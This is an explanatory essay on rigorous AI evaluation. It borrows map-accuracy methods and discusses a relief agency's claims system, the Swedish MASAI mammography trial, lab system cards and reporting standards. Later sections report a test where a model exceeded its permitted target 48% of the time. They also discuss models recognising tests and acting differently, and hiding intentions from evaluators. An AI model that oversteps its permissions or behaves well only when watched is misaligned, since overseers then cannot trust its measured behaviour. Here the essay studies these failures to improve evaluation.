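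They also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may be slow to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Commit counts are evidence of how much developers do, and release counts are evidence of how much they finish. Downloads and ratings come closer to measuring value, but only for software offered to the public, not for software a company writes for its own use.

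## Justify the step from a score to a decision

Suppose the relief agency finds a better system, and inspectors confirm that it classified 960 of the 1,000 past homes correctly. The last two of the five claims between a score and a decision still need evidence. The fourth is that the system will be as accurate on future aid claims, and the fifth is that 96% accuracy is good enough for the agency to give or refuse aid based on the system's output alone.

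### Checking the part that matters

A map can be accurate worldwide but poor in the place where someone wants to use it. *Local vs. Global* (2024) tested several global land-cover maps in Murang'a, a county in Kenya. The maps did badly there and contradicted each other, although an earlier study had found them more accurate worldwide and in Europe than they were in Murang'a. The European Space Agency's map labelled 1.7% of the county as built-up, another global map labelled 19.9%, and a map made specially for the county labelled 21.0%. These figures come from counting mapped pixels, so none is a reliable estimate of the built-up area, but the two global maps can't both be nearly right.

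A global accuracy figure can't reveal a failure like this. Murang'a covers about 2,500 square kilometres, so mislabelling the entire county would lower a map's overall accuracy by less than 0.002 percentage points. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore encourage map users to assess their own sub-region against the accuracy they require. Users can start with the global sample points inside it and add more until the estimate is precise enough. A small region may contain no global sample points. If 21,000 sampled clusters were spread evenly over the world's land, a county the size of Murang'a would have about one chance in three of containing even one.

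For an AI system, the equivalent of a sub-region is a type of case. Suppose 900 of the agency's past claims were in English and 100 in Spanish, and the system was right about 882 of the English claims and 78 of the Spanish ones. Its accuracy is 96% overall but only 78% on Spanish claims. A simple random sample of 200 claims would include only about 20 in Spanish, so the agency would do better to check all 100.

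Accuracy can also vary with the task, the user group and the difficulty of the case. A system that judges wind damage well may be poor at flood damage, and people who file a claim alone may describe the damage less clearly than people who have help. The agency can't test every combination. Five languages, four kinds of damage, three user groups and three levels of difficulty make 180 combinations, which would take 9,000 inspections at 50 per combination. It has to choose a few groups where it has reason to expect trouble, and it should do so before it sees the results. If it looks at 20 groups afterwards, on average one will have a 95% interval that misses the true figure by chance.

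If the system fails on Spanish claims, the agency can still use it for English ones, as long as it narrows the decision claim to cover only English.

### Testing a judgment directly

Past claims can show whether the system's judgments were right, but not whether they are better than the caseworkers' judgments the agency relies on now. A blinded panel can help the agency compare them. Inspectors who have visited the homes rate the system's and a caseworker's written judgments of each one, presented in the same format, without knowing which is which. If caseworkers are right about 90% of homes, the system's 96% looks better than it did without the comparison.

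Cases with known outcomes are quicker to use because nobody has to wait for the answer, but the model may have already seen it. OpenAI avoided this problem in Bio-Probe, a test it calls exploratory (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly, and the model estimated the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Results like these are good reference answers, but there are few of them. If a model's estimates fell on the correct side of 50% for 15 of the 21 results, the margin of error on its accuracy would be about 19 percentage points, and larger if results from the same academic resemble each other.

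Neither method shows how well the system performs on live claims. The agency can find out by running the system in the background for two months while caseworkers keep making the decisions, then sending inspectors to a random sample of the homes. If people who apply online have started to tailor their claims to the software, the measured accuracy will reflect that. But a background run doesn't show what caseworkers do once they see the system's advice. They may trust it too much, or ignore it when it is right.

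To learn that, the agency needs a trial that randomly assigns claims to two groups, with caseworkers seeing the system's judgment in only one. Inspectors then visit the homes without knowing which group each claim was in. If each group has 1,000 claims and a fifth of the homes are uninhabitable, there would be about 200 uninhabitable homes per group. If the system's advice cut the share of those homes that caseworkers miss from 20% to 10%, the trial would detect the improvement about four times in five. It probably wouldn't detect a cut from 20% to 18%.

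*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how such trials can go wrong. People in the control group may use AI anyway, colleagues who use it may share what they learned with them, and the developer may update the model during the trial. The agency could reduce these problems by fixing the model version and assigning whole offices instead of single claims. Assigning whole offices would require more claims, because claims from the same office form a cluster. The guidelines also recommend treating each result as evidence about "a specific configuration", meaning one version of the AI, used by certain people for certain tasks.

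### The Swedish mammography trial

One of the largest randomized trials of AI shows how much depends on which outcome a reader looks at. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this or to AI-supported reading, in which software decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main results:

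| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | ratio 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the woman's last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

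The trial still met its aim, because it was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a large rise in interval cancers rather than to prove a fall. An earlier analysis had found that AI-supported reading cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and a health service that wants this saving needs to know that it won't lead to too many missed cancers. The researchers therefore decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%, and the top of the interval, 18%, is just below that. To establish a fall of 12%, they would have needed over half a million women.

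Sensitivity is producer's accuracy for cancer, with interval cancers counted as missed. It rose by 6.7 points, and this difference was significant. But it was a secondary outcome, and the guidelines for AI trials would require stronger evidence (p below 0.005) for a new causal claim. The increase also combines two effects, more cancers found at screening and fewer interval cancers afterwards. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. They therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

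Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, so finding more of them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Most of the extra cancers found in the trial were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of benefit. Fewer interval cancers would be better evidence, because those cancers did cause harm later.

However, interval cancers are an insensitive measure of how well someone reads a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases. If Sweden is similar, a reader who caught half of the cancers that were visible would reduce interval cancers by only about 16%. A real improvement in reading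 could easily reduce them by too little for the trial to confirm.

The researchers were similarly careful with an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052), but they reported this only as evidence that detection had not declined.

The results may not apply to every woman or every product. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts rose from 60% to 71.1% with AI. Screening still missed more than a quarter of cancers in this group, which these women would not expect from the overall sensitivity of 80.5%. Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue.

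The trial also used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5%, against 45.0% for version 1.7). A hospital that judged the upgrade by the cancers found at screening would expect fewer misses, but the new version was no better on the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

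A health service can conclude from the trial that this way of combining AI with radiologists saves work without raising interval cancers by more than a fifth. The trial didn't test AI reading mammograms without a radiologist, and none of these outcomes measures deaths from breast cancer.

### Setting the threshold and the burden of proof

The trial passed with a 20% margin, which allows up to about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. With a 15% margin, the same data would have failed. Choosing a margin requires a value judgment about how many extra cancers to accept for a 44% reduction in work, and reasonable people could pick either figure. The researchers picked theirs before they had the data, so they could not have fitted it to the result.

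The agency has set its threshold at 95% but must also decide what to do when the margin of error spans it. If it accepts a system only when the whole interval lies above 95%, the evaluation must show that the system meets the threshold. A system that is right 97% of the time would need about 280 checks for the bottom of its interval to reach 95% in a typical sample. A system that is right 96% of the time would need about 1,475. If the agency instead rejects a system only when the whole interval lies below 95%, a small and careless evaluation helps the system, because a wide interval nearly always reaches the threshold. The agency should choose the first rule when a wrong decision is hard to undo, as when a family moves back into a house that then collapses.

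### How companies argue that a model is safe

AI companies also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Low scores on these tests are reassuring, so a weak test makes the model look safer. Until mid-2025, the companies mostly argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and critics objected that their reports didn't explain why the results supported this. OpenAI's o3 equalled or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion, or what scores would have led to a different one. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison.

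The critics also argued that companies did too little to get the best performance out of their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

A conclusion can be right even if its explanation is missing. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work, and OpenAI could have argued that o3's scores showed only that the model could answer the questions. But OpenAI didn't write that argument down, so readers can't check it.

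Later in 2025, the leading companies began to acknowledge that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and to rely on safeguards instead. For example, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the models' tests and safeguards, treats the models as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity and concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In September 2026 OpenAI went further, reporting in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

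With this change, the company no longer has to show that the model can't do harm, but it has to show that attackers can't get past the safeguards or steal the model, which is also a difficult claim of absence. Outsiders can test part of that claim. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused one set of biology requests that it should have refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards refused them throughout.

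Testing the layers separately revealed a weakness that the full safeguards would have hidden. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, though, because OpenAI knew by then which behaviour SecureBio was measuring. To find out whether the fix works more widely, a tester needs requests that the developer doesn't know about.

### Two claims from recent system cards

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Experts used the model on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports.

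Some results suggest that the model is powerful. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the allowed 16 hours without the model. Other results are reassuring. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

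The conclusion therefore depends on how much weight each result gets. The model is nearly 80% more helpful than Opus 5.5 if days saved matter most, but still a long way from dangerous if feasibility does. The participants' opinions are also a weak substitute for a comparison group working on the same problem without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision and thinks most decisions of this kind turn out well, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

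The second claim comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which calls the model OpenAI's "most aligned", meaning roughly the most likely to do what people intend. The announcement concludes that customers can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". As part of the evidence, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

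If both models ran under the same conditions, that is a large improvement on this test. The announcement uses it to support a claim about judgment in general, which would also have to hold for tasks unlike the test. OpenAI had based the test on an earlier incident, so readers also need to know how close the test was to the model's training. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a clarification of this to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), along with a statement that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That statement fairly describes what the test can support, and it should have appeared beside the 0% in the announcement.

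The presentation has improved in one respect since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests it used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which results bore on the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further and builds its conclusion about misaligned models from numbered claims that a critic can challenge one at a time. Some of those claims could still be wrong for the same reason. The report cites both Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but both are weaker evidence than they look if models can hide their intentions from tests.

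### Expert judgment or fixed thresholds

Developers have good reasons not to let one number decide. The tests stand in for harms that nobody can try out, so a threshold set in advance may turn out to mean little. Google DeepMind's score rose from 0.15 to 0.72 with no change in the model, and a threshold of 0.5 would have led to opposite decisions. Experts can also notice that two results conflict, as with Mythos 5.2, and ask why. A developer that publishes a fixed pass mark has a reason to train its models towards it. Thresholds can also become outdated, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revised those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

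Unaided judgment can drift when developers compare each new model with the last, as they often do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly from the fact that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged very low. This argument is sensible when the older model is the stronger one. But when each new model is slightly stronger than the last, small increases in risk add up. If experts accept a 10% increase every time, no single decision looks wrong, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times as high.

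The mammography trial suggests a compromise in which a developer writes down, before testing, which results would change its decision and why. Its experts could still overrule these criteria afterwards if they published their reasons. For Mythos 5.2, the developer might have committed to treating any report that scored 6 out of 10 for feasibility as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. This cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, like the 20% margin, but readers would know how close the model had come, and the developer would have to explain any change to the cutoff.

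### When the system can recognise the test

A developer can train an AI model towards a test, on purpose or by accident, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Map makers have never had to deal with this problem. They have to repeat their assessments because land changes over time, but neither the land nor the map changes because somebody is checking it.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, and a simple calculation shows how that could be true. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the evaluator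 will observe a rate of

(1 − a) × u.

If a is 50% and u is 5%, the observed rate is 2.5%. If the next model recognises 80% of the tests and the observed rate is still 2.5%, u has risen to 12.5%. The evaluator sees no change in the observed rate, although the new model is two and a half times as likely to misbehave when it does not treat the situation as a test.

The calculation is an extreme case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, and then its awareness doesn't distort the score. Evaluators also can't measure *a* directly. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it may recognise other tests without mentioning them. Evaluation awareness therefore widens the uncertainty about behaviour in use by an amount nobody can yet calculate, and collecting more test cases of the same kind doesn't reduce that added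 uncertainty.

More realistic tests help because the model is less able to recognise them as tests. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating traffic from its staff's coding agents. The most direct evidence comes from real use, where there is no test to recognise. An operator can have people examine a random sample of the model's finished work. The sample will seldom contain very rare harms, and it comes too late to inform the first decision to release the model. That delay is a reason to start with a small group of users.

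The relief agency can check its system in the same way after starting to rely on it. Inspectors could visit 50 randomly chosen homes each month, and the agency could suspend the system if it was wrong about six or more. As long as the system stays right about 96% of homes, a false alarm will occur about once in 70 months. If its accuracy falls to 86%, because the developer has updated it or the next storm is different, the check has a 72% chance of catching the change in the first month and a 92% chance by the end of the second.

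## Write the evaluation report

An official deciding whether to use the claims system may have five minutes to read its evaluation, while a reviewer may spend a day checking it. One page can serve both if it leads with the result, records how the evaluators got it and comes with a data annex.

Tyukavina and colleagues list what map makers should report in three tables, one each for the sampling design, the response design and the analysis. Map makers should describe the population, how they selected the sample, where the reference labels came from and how they trained the labelers. They should also publish the error matrix in proportions of the region, the overall accuracy, the user's and producer's accuracy of each class, a standard error for every figure and the formulas they used.

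None of the tables has an entry for the decision a map will support, probably because a global map has users with many different purposes. An AI evaluation often serves a single decision, so the template below starts with that decision. It also adds entries for the system's version, the grader's errors and untested inferences.

### A one-page template

The last column describes the agency's original system, with some further invented details about the inspections.

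| Entry | What to write | Storm claims |
|---|---|---|
| Decision claim | The statement someone will act on, with its thresholds, as written before the test | The system can decide on emergency aid without a caseworker. It will judge at least 95% of homes correctly and miss at most 5% of uninhabitable ones over the next six months. |
| Version | The exact system, its instructions and settings, and the test date | Version 3.1 with the agency's own instructions, tested in May |
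| Population and frame | The cases the claim covers, the list that supplied the sample, and what the list leaves out | Target: claims in the next six months. Frame: 1,000 past claims, none of them filed on paper. |
| Sampling | Unit, selection method, strata, clusters and reason for the sample size | Simple random samples of 200 of the 9,000 factual fields and 200 of the 1,000 judgments. No clusters. Planned margin for judgments: 7 points. |
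| Reference answers | Who produced them, from what evidence, what they knew, and how often they agreed | Clerks checked fields against the documents. Inspectors visited homes without knowing the system's judgments. They were unsure about 40 homes. A second inspector visited 50 homes at random and agreed on 46. |
| Grader error | The grader's sensitivity and specificity, and any correction | No automated grader. If inspectors err independently, each is right about 96% of the time. Correcting for this would raise the score for judgments from 60% to 61%. |
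| Error matrix | Right and wrong answers for each class, weighted if necessary | Of 40 uninhabitable homes, the system found 24 and missed 16. Of 160 habitable homes, it recognised 96 and wrongly flagged 64. |
| Results | Each kind of output separately, with 95% margins of error | Judgments right: 60% ± 7. Uninhabitable homes found: 60% ± 15. Flagged homes that are uninhabitable: 27% ± 9. Fields right: 98% ± 2. |
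| Deviations | Every departure from the plan, and how much it could matter | Inspectors could not enter six homes and judged them from the street. If all six verdicts are wrong, the score for judgments is between 57% and 63%. |
| Untested inferences | What a reader might assume without evidence | That the system does as well on live claims, paper claims or damage from another kind of storm |
| Conclusion | Whether the evidence supports the decision claim | It does not. |

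The entry for deviations includes a calculation so that readers don't have to guess whether the deviation involving six homes mattered. It didn't, because even 63% is far below the threshold.

Under Tyukavina and colleagues' star ratings, the inspections would earn all three stars for independence, because the agency didn't build the system and the inspectors hadn't seen its answers. They would probably earn two for the quality of the reference answers. A third star requires a check such as having experts settle every doubtful label together, so the agency should have sent a second inspector to the 40 doubtful homes as well as the random 50.

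### Rewriting the headline

The old headline was "The system is 94% accurate." A better one for this decision would be:

> The system judged only 60% of damaged homes correctly, and it missed 16 of the 40 uninhabitable homes in our sample. It should not decide who receives aid. It copied 98% of factual fields correctly.

The 94.2% can stay in the annex, for comparison with vendors who publish only an overall figure. It should appear with its weights, so that readers can see how little the judgments count toward it.

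The report leads with the worst figure because that figure matters most to the decision claim, though the vendor might object that this is as selective as leading with the best. If the agency wanted the system only to copy data from documents, the report would lead with field accuracy, and the judgments would hardly matter.

But that decision would need a different test. If 2% of the 9,000 fields are wrong, the 180 errors could be spread over 180 claims or concentrated in as few as 20. The difference matters a lot to a clerk who has to correct the records, but a sample of 200 separate fields can't show it. The agency would have to sample whole claims and report the share with no errors.

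### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers of another organisation's report can use the following list. A sign of failure is a reason to ask for more information and doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What decision does the result support? | The report names a broad ability, such as "claims processing", and no decision. |
| Does the output that matters most have its own score? | One percentage covers both copied facts and judgments. |
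| How did the cases get into the test? | The report calls them "representative" without saying how anyone selected them. |
| What did the people who wrote the reference answers know? | They corrected the system's answers instead of writing their own. |
| How many bad outputs does the grader pass? | The report gives only an overall rate of agreement with people. |
| Can a reader recompute the headline from the matrix? | There is no matrix, or every row has the same round total and no weights. |
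| What does the margin of error include? | It reflects thousands of automated grades but not the few hundred human checks behind them. |
| What went wrong during the evaluation? | The report lists no problems, but the results cover fewer cases than the sample. |
| What result would have changed the decision? | The threshold first appears next to the score that passes it. |
| Is this the version people will use? | The developer has updated the system since the test. |

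### Validation stages

CEOS, the committee of space agencies that endorsed the mapping protocol, sorts satellite products into four stages by how thoroughly they have been checked. The right-hand column below is a proposal for AI systems, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Stage | Land-cover map | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sample that may be small, non-random or limited to part of the period mapped | A score on a public benchmark or another convenient set of cases |
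| 2 | A probability sample of more than 30 places for the whole period, published in a peer-reviewed journal, but with flaws or gaps in the method or its description | A probability sample of cases from the intended use, with methods open to outside reviewers, but with a gap such as an unchecked grader |
| 3 | A published probability sample that follows good practice throughout, with standard errors for all accuracy figures | A decision claim written in advance, blind reference answers of known quality, and separate results with margins of error for each kind of output, all from a probability sample |
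| 4 | A stage 3 assessment that the map makers update with each new version or added year | A stage 3 evaluation that the operator repeats when the system or the incoming cases change substantially |

Tyukavina and colleagues advise map makers to aim straight for stage 3 with a new map, or for stage 4 if they plan to update it. The proposal leaves out journal review because a model may be obsolete before a journal publishes its evaluation. An outside reviewer with access to the data could do the same job faster.

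A stage describes the evidence about a system, not how good the system is. The agency's evaluation could reach stage 3 even though the system is right about only 60% of homes. A vendor could advertise "stage 3" as a mark of quality, so the stage should never appear without the results. A stage should also apply to only one decision claim and one version.

Some evaluations can't get beyond stage 1 on this scale. For example, nobody can draw a random sample of future attempts to misuse a model, so a carefully built set of invented attempts may be the best evidence available. A low stage would then be a reason for readers to be cautious about the result, but not a reason to skip the test.

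### Budget and updates

In 2006, Strahler and colleagues suggested that at least a third of a mapping project's cost and effort should go to validation. Tyukavina and colleagues repeat the advice, with a minimum of 30% in their summary, and want that money kept separate from the training data budget.

Suppose the agency's whole project costs $300,000 and each inspection costs $250. A third of the budget pays for 400 inspections. The first evaluation uses 250 of them, including those by the second inspector, which leaves 150 for later versions. If the agency also inspects 50 homes a month once the system is in use, the remaining inspections run out in three months, so monitoring needs its own budget.

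A fixed share is a crude rule, because precision depends on the number of cases checked. A $30 million project doesn't need 100 times as many inspections, and a $30,000 project that made only a tenth as many would have a much wider margin of error. The rule is still useful during planning, when the sample size is still unknown and developers could easily spend the whole budget on the system. An agency that buys a system should apply the rule to the cost of its own project, not to what the developer spent training the model.

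Map makers also struggle to keep validation up to date. Tyukavina and colleagues say a lack of dedicated funding is a major obstacle to stage 4, although Europe's Copernicus programme now regularly updates the validation of its global land-cover maps as part of its service.

The agency can start cheaply by running each new version on the same 200 claims, since the inspectors' verdicts describe the homes and stay valid for every version. This works only as long as the developer hasn't seen those verdicts. The old claims also can't show whether the new version is accurate for a different storm, so the agency should add some recent ones each time.

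### What AI reporting standards cover

Several groups have tried to improve how evaluators report AI results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and provides a three-page template. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers scattered results and documentation into one record for each benchmark and model.

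NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on NIST's work. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for evaluators to publish the question, test conditions, answer and score for every test case.

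They differ in whether they would have exposed the gap between the storm system's fields and its judgments.

| Effort | What it covers | What it leaves out | Would it have exposed the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Number and type of questions, grading, model version, uncertainty, human scores, results that would change the conclusion | The quality of the evaluation itself, and separate scores for each type of question | Probably not |
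| Evaluation Cards | Test settings, documentation, who reported a score, and which part of a benchmark it comes from | Rigour, and any result that nobody has published | Only if the evaluator published the judgments as a separate part |
| International Network guidance | Separate measurement of sub-components, checks on automated graders, full logs | How to interpret results | Yes, if the evaluator followed it |
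| Item-level release | Every question, answer and score | A summary, and a guarantee that the reference answers are right | Yes, for anyone who sorted the answers by type |

The International Network gives the most direct advice on this problem, which is to find out whether the thing being measured has sub-components and measure those separately. It also explains that such gaps arise because evaluators, once they decide to automate the grading, tend to favour things that are "readily machine-scoreable" over what they really want to know. The agency's test has nine factual fields for every judgment, and software can check only the fields.

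The guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the cases to tune the instructions and settings and 20–30% for the final score. This could harm a small evaluation. With 200 inspected homes, it would leave 40 to 60 for the score, giving a margin of error of 12 to 15 points. The agency should instead follow the guidance's footnote, which says that the number of cases matters more than the percentages.

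Following STREAM would probably not have revealed the gap, because an evaluator could meet the relevant criteria with the headline score alone. The report would state that there were 10,000 answers, describe both types, and give a mean of 94.2% with its margin of error. Even a careful reader couldn't work out the score for the judgments alone from that.

STREAM is stronger on details that change what a score means. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One test measures how well models troubleshoot virology lab procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick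 every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report named the format, but readers had no way of knowing that it could hide an improvement.

Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Gemini's six results for comparison. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others, but the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

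Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one test in the three reports, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and saying what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly. These figures involve judgment, and the three people who made the comparison had also helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to object before finalising the figures. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether companies follow it.

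Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results, in much less depth. Their tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and lets a reader trace a score to its source. For instance, GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no other party's score to compare it with.

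They also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This figure probably understates how much benchmark authors document. The tool had a matching documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is very likely one without a record. Part of the gap therefore comes from what the tool collected rather than what the authors published. A filled field also shows only that someone wrote something there, not that the work was rigorous.

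Item-level data can reveal divisions that the evaluator never thought of. In an old deduction test from the bAbI set, the model is given a list of which animals fear which others and has to name what a particular animal is afraid of. The pattern of models' successes and failures depended on whether the right answer was "sheep", "wolf" or one of the other animals, which shouldn't matter in a test of logic. Models may have been guessing from learned associations about which animals are frightening.

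A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, separated questions that rely on recall from those that need applied judgment. This split is close to the difference between the agency's fields and judgments, and it didn't show in the benchmark's subject labels. The evidence is tentative because GPT-5 proposed the group names and people then revised them.

### Leaks, confidentiality, expense and unread detail

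If an evaluator publishes test questions, developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. The item-level paper suggests withholding some questions, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a delay. Another option is a sequestered test set, which an independent body keeps private. NIST's evaluation programme, which PYMNTS reported on in July 2026, uses this method and starts with models that handle both images and text.

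If an evaluator keeps its test set secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key. Auditors were able to find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. Tyukavina and colleagues let map makers withhold reference labels to keep a test set independent, but ask them to say so prominently and to publish evidence of the labels' quality, such as how often interpreters agreed. An AI evaluator could do the same and release the full set once it is no longer in use.

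In the storm example, the agency can't publish claim files with names and addresses, but it can publish 200 rows that give only the system's judgment, the inspector's verdict and how sure the inspector was. Anyone could rebuild the error matrix from those rows. With biological tests, even a question may be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen.

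An outside statement helps only if it is specific. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods. A sentence like "External experts reviewed our tests" is almost useless to a reader. The statement should name the reviewers and list what they saw and what they were not allowed to see.

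Publishing the data takes less work than evaluating the system. The system has already produced its answers and the inspectors have made their visits, so the remaining work is cleaning, checking and uploading the data. That can still be a burden for a small organisation, and somebody has to maintain any shared archive for years.

Getting people to read the detail is a harder problem. Policy specialists interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said officials have little time to piece together technical results. The tool therefore opens with a plain-language summary, and researchers can switch to a version that lists the missing settings. The interviewees generally liked it, but there has not yet been a systematic study of how people use it. The one-page template depends on the same untested hope that people who won't read an annex will read a page.

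### Why guidance is not enough

Map makers have had good guidance for decades, but many have not followed it. *Trends in Remote Sensing Accuracy Assessment Approaches* (Morales-Barquero, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) reviewed two decades of practice and found that only 32% of papers included an accuracy assessment that others could reproduce.

People who came to mapping from machine learning brought their own reporting habits. Maxwell's *Convolutional Neural Network* summarises a review of 100 papers that used deep learning, and reports that few included a complete error matrix. Five of the 12 papers that classified whole image tiles included one, but all five scaled it as if every class were equally common.

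Maxwell shows that this can hide a much lower user's accuracy for a rare class. A classifier found more than 99% of the examples of each of six land-cover classes. When all classes were equally common, its user's accuracy for barren land was also above 99%. In the region around Chesapeake Bay, where barren land covers about 0.3% of the area, it would be 76%. The guidance on weighting was more than 20 years old by then, but these authors were following the conventions of computer vision.

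Gatekeepers such as journals may have more influence than guidance. CEOS keeps a public list of land-cover maps with good validation, and its reviewers can leave out a map whose makers don't describe their methods. Tyukavina and colleagues observe that most large-scale maps in reputable journals have reached stage 2 or 3, while many maps still appear elsewhere without a rigorous check. But careful teams may be more likely to submit to reputable journals, so the journals may not be the cause of the difference.

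AI evaluation has few gatekeepers so far. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluators to show that their results are reproducible and hold outside the test. A buyer like the relief agency doesn't have to wait for regulators. It could include the template in its next call for bids and reject any vendor that leaves the results row blank or fills it with a single percentage.
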